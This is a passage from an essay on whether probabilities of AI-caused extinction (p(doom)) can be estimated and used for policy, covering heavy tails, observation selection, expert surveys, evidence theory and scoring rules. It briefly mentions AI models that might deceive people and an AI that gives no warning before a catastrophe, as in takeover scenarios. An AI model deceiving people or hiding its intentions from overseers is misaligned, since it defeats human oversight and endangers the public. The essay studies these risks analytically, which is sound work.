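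*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. It answers the objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of Hubinger's 10%, but he can't use the possibility of error to defend it, because the formula barely changes a number that large. Ord and colleagues give a good reason to distrust an estimate of 1 in 10 million, but not to prefer 10% to 0.38%.

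### Heavy-tailed harms

The largest adult weighs only a few times as much as the average one, so a sample of a hundred people gives a good idea of the average weight. Deaths in wars and epidemics are different, because one rare event can kill more people than all the others combined. Statisticians call such distributions *heavy-tailed* (or fat-tailed). Imagine a technology that causes three sizes of accident:

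| Deaths in the accident | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The expected total is 11,100 deaths a year, and the rarest kind of accident accounts for 90% of it. Someone who watched this technology for a century would probably see about ten of the smallest accidents and neither of the two larger kinds. They would conclude that the technology kills about 100 people a year, less than 1% of the true average.

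In a 2022 paper, Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors used heavy tails to attack superforecasting, which they called a "masquerade". They wanted to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, responded with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*. One worry the paper attributes to the critics is that forecasters might become 10% more accurate about next year's ordinary temperature changes, yet miss a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

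A single probability also leaves out how bad the event would be. In the example above, a forecaster could correctly put the annual chance of an accident that kills at least a million people at about 0.1%. The forecast would earn the same score whether the next such accident killed a million people or a billion. This matters for a threshold such as the death of 10% of humanity, which treats a disaster with seven billion survivors like one with none. It matters less for extinction, which does not vary in severity. Heavy tails are therefore a weak objection to stating a p(doom), but they are a strong reason not to infer from AI's limited harms so far that its future harms will be limited too.

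Tetlock and colleagues reply that superforecasting was never meant to measure extreme risks. The United States intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his co-authors concede there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, but say nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping, because nobody had tested them on rare events.

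Critics of extreme caution mainly argue that it also rests on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims about risk are frivolous, and would restrict their precautions to processes in which harm multiplies and threatens a whole system, as in an epidemic. But somebody still has to decide whether genetically modified crops, a particle collider or AI belongs in that category. Someone who wants to stop AI but not the crops presumably thinks AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Without such comparisons, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto any technology.

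Tetlock and colleagues use rough figures for forecasting skill to show how trying to miss fewer threats produces more false alarms. To catch half of the real threats, a superforecaster has to wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones, and an ordinary forecaster 31%. To catch 99%, the superforecaster has to wrongly flag 90% of the harmless ones, and the ordinary forecaster 96%. Skill therefore helps most when people are willing to miss some threats. If one alarming story in 1,000 were true, a government that insisted on catching 99% of the true ones would act on roughly 900 false stories for every true one, even with superforecasters advising it. That might still be right if the precautions were cheap and the disaster was extinction, but it depends on the probability that a given story is true.

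Tetlock has since joined the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that looks for clues to large disasters in smaller ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and if those losses arrive faster than predicted, that will be a reason to raise the estimates for the larger ones. Such a pattern would be weaker evidence about an AI that gives no warning, like the one in *AI 2027*.

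Replacing single numbers with ranges doesn't always make the risk look worse. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, modelled uncertainty about AI with whole distributions and concluded that people should move towards the lower end of what they already believed. He recommends spending much more on finding out whether humanity lives in a high-risk or a low-risk world. A risk with a heavy tail can be large even when the record so far is reassuring, but this doesn't establish that AI has such a tail, or how much probability lies in it.

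### Missing evidence

Rowe and Beard raised a problem with using past frequencies to estimate extinction risk, which is that people can only ever observe a history in which humanity survived. The same problem affects the argument that Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, makes in Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman thinks that humanity will get plenty of chances to learn from AI security failures, and he says that people can tell many stories about how history might have gone badly, but it never did.

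The problem arose in the debate about particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that the accelerators were safe because cosmic rays cause similar or more violent collisions all the time, and the Earth and the Moon are still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival doesn't prove much. If such collisions destroyed most planets, every observer would still be on a planet that had survived.

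*Observation selection* can make a large difference to an estimate of risk. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the natural risk of extinction is 1% or 10% per century, and then learns that humanity has survived ten centuries. The chance of surviving that long is 90% if the risk is 1%, and 35% if it is 10%. An ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 28%. According to the observation-selection argument, it should stay at 50%, because anyone able to do the calculation would find that humanity had survived, whichever risk was real.

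Critics doubt that survival is such weak evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. It is good evidence that the marksmen missed on purpose. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates based on the historical record.

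The critics' case seems especially strong for dangers that appeared after people did. Someone who believed in 1945 that humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every year would have given it about a 1-in-5,000 chance of lasting until 2026. It is hard to believe that the survivors shouldn't count their survival as evidence against that estimate. A defender of the selection argument can reply that Leslie's prisoner existed before the shots, whereas an asteroid that struck 100 million years ago might have prevented humans from ever existing. This difference may be enough to defend the selection argument when it is applied to ancient disasters, but not when it is applied to nuclear weapons or AI.

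Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that the selection effect could not distort in the same way, and found it in the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues stress that the collider in New York had run for five years on a flawed safety argument. But the risk still looked tiny after Tegmark and Bostrom had repaired the argument, so a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that there is a real danger.

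For AI, the selection effect is probably a minor issue. It doesn't affect the mammal figure much, since people can observe the extinction of other species. It also doesn't hide smaller disasters, because a war or an AI accident that killed 10% of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. The absence of such accidents so far is evidence about the systems people have used, but much weaker evidence about superhuman AI, mainly because nobody has used any yet.

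### Familiarity with the arguments

If the low estimates came mostly from people who had never studied the arguments for concern, that would be a reason to trust those estimates less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this possibility with a survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

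Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Many knew little about AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

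People who knew more about the research tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

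The correlation of −0.23 is weak, with differences in familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms well and were far more worried than everyone else. There were at most about ten of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme through which Field conducted the survey. About 90% of the people he emailed did not answer, and he acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

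Even a strong correlation would not show that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the subject is silly. Astrologers know more about astrology than astronomers do and also believe in it more, but this is no evidence that the planets influence people's lives.

Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped to separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the difficulty of controlling AI, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the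 survey, and five minutes of reading is very different from years of study. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it provided very little evidence for it, and no other part of his study could have supported it directly.

What people are familiar with also matters. Mike Winer, who gave up a career in physics to join the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, has found that those who understand AI best are the most frightened, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian report based on a New York Times article. Others regard his community as an echo chamber whose members live and work together. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* summarises a different objection from Marcus, an AI critic, that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields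 from which they expect the extinction to come. An AI researcher may understand well why a model might deceive people but know hardly anything about how difficult it is to make a virus. A good estimate needs both kinds of knowledge, but Field asked only about AI.

### Timothy Gowers changes his mind about his own arguments

Mathematicians are useful witnesses here because most did not choose their profession out of an interest in AI. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president that the speed of AI development is very worrying. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see this independently of the AI companies. They are well placed to judge how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, but they have no special knowledge of how likely a more capable AI would be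 to kill everyone.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the British mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers tries to work out the answer for himself. He explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had just received a Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety.

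Tsimerman wants everyone who can help to do so, including mathematicians, and Gowers supports him with an expected value calculation. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This requires a fall of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If they removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save about 800,000 lives on average. A fall from 30% to 29.9% saves as many lives as one from 1% to 0.9%, but the size of the risk still matters, because nobody can lower a risk of 0.01% by 0.1 percentage points.

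Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject. He used to worry about climate change instead, and he was afraid that reading about AI would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He compares this to his decision not to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that it turned its readers into vegetarians. Other people may avoid the arguments about AI for similar reasons, which would help explain why people who are unfamiliar with them tend to be less concerned, though it wouldn't show whether the arguments are correct.

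He thinks of the debate as layers. The first consists of the objections that occur to people as soon as they hear about the risk, the second of the standard replies, the third of replies to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. He mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments.

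The usual second-layer reply is the argument from instrumental convergence, and Thorstad's question about how far a real system would go belongs to the third. Someone who stops at the first layer may give a low estimate for a bad reason, and someone who stops at the second may be too confident in a high one.

Gowers then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. It helped him organise his thoughts, but he writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will realise that others have answered those reasons, and that they need replies of their own.

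## The case that no usable probability exists

Gowers doesn't know how worried to be about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone else knows well enough to give a government a probability. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024, and reissued the piece in autumn 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

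Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that the two of them predict an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without seeing their evidence. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone a reason, because people can ignore the tip. But a government that uses a forecast to justify a law restricting people's freedom has to be able to explain the forecast, and it can do that only if the forecaster has explained it first. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic: reasoning from past cases (induction), reasoning from a theory (deduction), or asking the sceptic to trust a subjective judgement.

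### Past cases, theories and judgement

Car insurers use induction, predicting a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but that choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to predict this way, but forecasters can still find comparisons. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, yet Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

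People have proposed estimating the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these cases provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and that AI differs from other forecasting problems in degree, but they think the past cases are too unlike this one to justify a number.

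A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and that only the jewel's location is unpredictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that something similar works for only one existential risk, asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and larger ones are rarer in a regular way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 asteroids of a certain energy hit the Earth each century, along with 100 that have ten times the energy and 10 that have a hundred times. If the pattern continues, an asteroid with a million times the original energy should hit about once in 100,000 years, even though nobody has seen it happen. Scientists can use data from nuclear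 tests and some physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture around the world. They can then calculate a probability from how often impacts of that size should occur.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries the same extrapolation on terrorism. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the trend line to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years, but titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data span about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the line has to continue for another seven. If it curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand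 times lower. The exponent that sets the line's slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years, and over seven factors of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Even the asteroid estimate becomes less reliable once it has to account for what people do, because physics can't give the probability that they would deflect the asteroid. AI risk depends on people from the start, and AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there is less data to extrapolate from. Some researchers have tried to build a theory by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it concerns only when such AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

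Theory can sometimes be enough to assess a risk that has no past cases. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others could calculate whether the reactions would release energy faster than the atmosphere lost it, and found that this would not happen. The article argues that people working on AI should show the same discipline. They can investigate as carefully, but they have no equations for when an AI would turn on people or how a society would respond.

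That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as a separate source of knowledge. They argue that a forecaster's intuition still has to come from past cases or from some theory, and that calling the result a subjective probability only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In the XPT, an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times higher than a superforecaster at the 25th. The participants' written rationales contained no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed, and Narayanan and Kapoor found the speculation in them no more credible than anyone else's. Even with better models, a forecaster would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can provide that number. A forecaster can't rely on a good track record either, because Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that ordinary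 scoring would almost never reveal a habit of overestimating very rare events.

### What the argument rules out

The central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that forecasts of AI extinction are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy" and mislead policymakers. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this is about a thousand times higher than any probability they would call techno-optimistic.

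Some people who like subjective probabilities accept part of this criticism. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members often attach numbers to their beliefs. There, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people meet probabilities in weather forecasts, surgery odds and polls, so they assume that an expert has followed an established procedure. Valentine's analogy is a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser sincerely believed the number.

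A political scientist makes a similar point in *We're all going to die?*, accepting percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept many other uses of forecasts. They don't object to forecasting extinction from AI as an academic activity, and they think such forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They want forecasters to predict AI's performance on realistic tasks and its effects on jobs or military spending, because results in those areas arrive soon enough to show who is good at predicting them. Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel at FRI.

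The follow-up essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* accepts numbers for some catastrophes. It criticizes governments for ignoring quantified warnings about pandemics. A 2019 report by a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank had described a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. People have lived through many pandemics, so such a warning has a basis in experience that a p(doom) lacks.

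Narayanan and Kapoor reject using p(doom) estimates to justify costly public policy, above all restrictions on AI development. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and would help even if the risk were negligible.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks readers to examine the actual paths to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims. Its authors have no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental disaster. Their advice is sensible, but anyone who examined the paths would still have to decide which were likely enough to worry about.

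### Errors without a limit

In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction in the next five years, and their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The highest answer was ten billion times the lowest. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania can still be fairly sure that it is between ten thousand and a billion, so a bad guess would be wrong by a factor of about 100,000 at most. Probabilities have no such lower limit, so a person could be wrong about the risk of extinction by a factor of a million or more without noticing anything absurd about the answer.

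Trying to be modest can make the error worse. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is roughly 700 times too high. Ed has assumed that an event he knows very little about must be fairly likely. titotal's counterexample is Vladimir Putin dying next year after slipping on a banana peel, which is clearly very unlikely even though nobody can calculate the chance.

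Ed's mistake is visible only because volcanologists have a better estimate. For AI, nobody can look up the answer to check whether a cautious-sounding 5% is 700 times too high. The banana peel is also a poor model for AI, because people understand accidental falls well enough to know that fatal ones are rare. The example does show that "I don't know" is no reason to answer either 5% or 0.01%.

Even agreement among experts may be weak evidence. titotal describes how a well-known researcher could casually suggest 5% for a new danger, after which colleagues start from that number and everyone else defers to the colleagues. If the researcher had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar if FRI repeats the XPT. Participants now know the 2022 medians and could start from them, so their answers might converge even if nobody has learned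 anything new.

### Who has to prove what

Soon after the 2024 essay appeared, a product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, published a reply in a personal capacity. The manager argued that everyone makes claims about the future anyway, and that words like "negligible" are vaguer than numbers. In the manager's example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000 and the worried person would raise it only to 10.2%. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, while the worried person gives it 80%. By comparing these estimates, the two can see that they also disagree about something that could happen soon.

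The example also contains a mistake. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1-in-1,000 risk after it is 1 in 100,000, so the sceptic can't consistently start from 1 in a million. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" each time instead of giving numbers.

The manager also recalled that Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while the press was still publishing articles saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because they favour forecasting questions that are answered within months. The reply is a good argument against a ban on stating probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose, but it is weaker evidence that a government could base an expensive law on a p(doom).

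A commenter on the essay raised a harder objection, that if nobody knows the probability, nobody can assume it is low. The commenter agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, although they find those reasons less persuasive. They leave these aside because advocates use high estimates to justify limits on people's freedom and so must defend their numbers. If anyone based restrictive policies on low estimates, those estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

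This is a reasonable answer to someone who says the risk is 10% and governments should therefore ban open releases of AI models, because the people who would lose by the ban are entitled to ask where the 10% comes from. But a burden of proof only determines who has to make the argument. If the advocate fails to justify 10%, it doesn't follow that the risk is 0.01%. A government that permits a dangerous technology also makes a choice on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

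In other cases, society places the burden of proof on the company. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, even though a refusal restricts the company's freedom. Chappell would treat AI similarly, because nobody can be confident that humanity would survive superintelligence. But AI companies could not use trials, as drug companies do, to show that their systems would never cause extinction. If they had to prove this, they could not build advanced AI at all, however safe it was. Chappell asks only for research and precautions, which is much easier to defend. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb also took on some of the burden themselves by checking whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

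Narayanan and Kapoor take a position on the risk too. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* it. This may be true, but it needs evidence as much as a claim that restrictions would reduce the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as something like a separate species. Readers who find that comparison convincing have a reason to expect a low risk, but the argument that the probability is unknown doesn't give other readers one.

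How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose that a rule requiring companies to report AI accidents would be justified if the risk of extinction were above 1 in 100,000, and a halt to AI development only if it were above 2%. The median superforecaster in the XPT, at 0.38%, and the median AI expert, at 3%, would both support the reporting rule but would disagree about the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against its intended target, expensive policies that only a high estimate could justify.

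Another reader of the essay pointed out that to judge a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the risk, and a more accurate p(doom) would not show this. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk if people do nothing, and for climate change they can model a world without climate policy. For AI, it is hard to say what development without any safety work would look like, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making them useful. A government could still ask forecasters to compare the risk with and without a particular law, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is entirely useless. But most people who publish a p(doom) don't provide that comparison.

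### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Forecasters could also keep their numbers and state how little they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how to do this with evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for measuring ignorance separately from randomness.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are several reasonable answers to the question of whether the next roll will show a star:

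- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side out of six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- A probability estimate might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. One of the three visible sides has a star, so the estimate is 1/3.

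The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three hidden sides. Once someone has seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability are the same number. Lohn thinks that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from missing information of this kind, and that asking experts for a single probability conceals this.

He also gives an example using characters from the board game Clue. If Mrs. Peacock is an 80% reliable witness and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, her accusation justifies 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her statement provides no information about him.

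An expert on AI risk can express all of this with three numbers that add up to one, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C and its Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, as C/(C + N). Two very different experts can therefore give the same probability:

[0.25, 0.75, 0]: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

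[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]: 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

The expert with no ignorance claims to know the odds as well as someone rolling a four-sided die. Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, and further research would not change the estimate, so a policymaker who trusts this expert has to decide whether to accept a one-in-four risk. The expert with 99.6% ignorance has hardly any evidence, and that evidence is three to one against a catastrophe. Belief is only 0.1%, but Plausibility is 99.7%. This gives a policymaker a strong reason to pay for research, because a little new evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction.

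Experts who disagree about the probability of catastrophe might still agree on part of the evidence. Lohn gives the example of an FRI study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in a catastrophe (the first number) but disagree about the evidence against it (the second) and how much they don't know (the third). Lohn doubts that they did agree on the first number, because the concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics were impressed by how slowly the world usually changes, but nobody asked the groups the extra question that would have settled it.

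An expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might state [0.15, 0, 0.85]. The formula for probability then divides 0.15 by 0.15 and gives 100%, which hardly anyone in that position would accept. An analyst could instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives 57.5%, but the same method turns the very ignorant expert's 25% into 49.9%. Converting the three numbers into a probability therefore requires an assumption about the part that nobody knows.

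Combining experts' estimates requires more assumptions. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst must decide whether the other 85% and 80% represent ignorance, in which case neither expert has offered evidence against a catastrophe, or confidence that it won't happen, in which case the experts partly contradict each other. Under the second interpretation, the combination rules multiply the experts' numbers, so both favour a catastrophe in 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% of cases, both reject it in 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, and they conflict in the remaining 29%. Yager's rule counts the 29% as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so the 3% becomes 0.03/0.71 = 4.2%.

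Lohn also tries a version that treats each expert as only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, he instead recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
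| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable and they share evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two experts' estimates can give a Belief anywhere between 3% and 32%. With more experts, the range becomes absurdly wide. If ten experts each say 15% and the analyst treats the other 85% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 80%. If the analyst treats the 85% as belief that there will be no catastrophe, the rule gives about 3 in 100 million. Both results assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is unrealistic for people who read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues.

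So the method mostly moves the guesswork to different numbers. In the die example, the ignorance of 3/6 is a fact because anyone can count the hidden sides. AI risk offers nothing similar to count, so an ignorance of 0.996 is as much a guess as a p(doom) of 25%, and so is an expert's reliability of 30%. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He mainly wants people to communicate risk better. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. They could ask Hubinger both questions without using any of the combination rules.

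Policymakers could not decide what to do from these answers alone. Lohn expects that high Plausibilities may lead to more aggressive policies, but this depends on who has the burden of proof. Given a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, a policymaker who follows Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether 0.1% is enough to justify a restriction. One who follows Chappell would ask why anyone should proceed without precautions when the evidence rules out so little.

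## Whether a forecasting record can show who is right about rare events

If no AI catastrophe has happened by September 2036, Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over the decade will look only slightly worse than it does today. Suppose someone now thinks he and the median superforecaster are equally likely to be right. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 90% if Hubinger is right and almost 100% if the superforecaster is right. After such a decade, this person should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of being right, down from 50%. Anyone who wants to choose between the two sooner has to look at how well they predict other things.

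### Two ways to score a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability once people know what happened. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Here both are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Logarithmic penalty = −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened)

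Suppose Clara thinks a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, and David thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000.

| | Brier, dam holds | Brier, dam fails | Logarithmic, dam holds | Logarithmic, dam fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (1%) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| David (0.01%) | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

David scores slightly better than Clara in each year the dam holds, but much worse in a year when it fails. Under the Brier score, a single failure cancels the lead David builds over about 200 years without a failure, and under the logarithmic score, over about 460. If dams like this one fail once in 10,000 years, David will still come out ahead in the long run, but his lead could take a very long time to show.

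Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this gives forecasters who are unsure of their own estimate a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. Suppose Clara thinks the dam's risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, even though her middle estimate is 0.1%. But this isn't really an exaggeration, because if she judged many dams this way and her uncertainty was justified, about 0.37% of them would fail.

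### How many questions it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious argument is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they predict. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of having the better score.

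Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling F from G would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. G's floor matters on only 1% of the questions, and even there it worsens G's score only slightly. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead is about 0.0001 per question in logarithmic score and 0.000001 in Brier score. Luck makes the scores vary from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so such a small lead shows up only over a huge number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable."

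This depends heavily on the assumption that F and G answer different questions. Most of the noise comes from one forecaster happening to get easier questions or luckier outcomes than the other. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on every question where the true probability is 1% or more, so all that noise cancels out.

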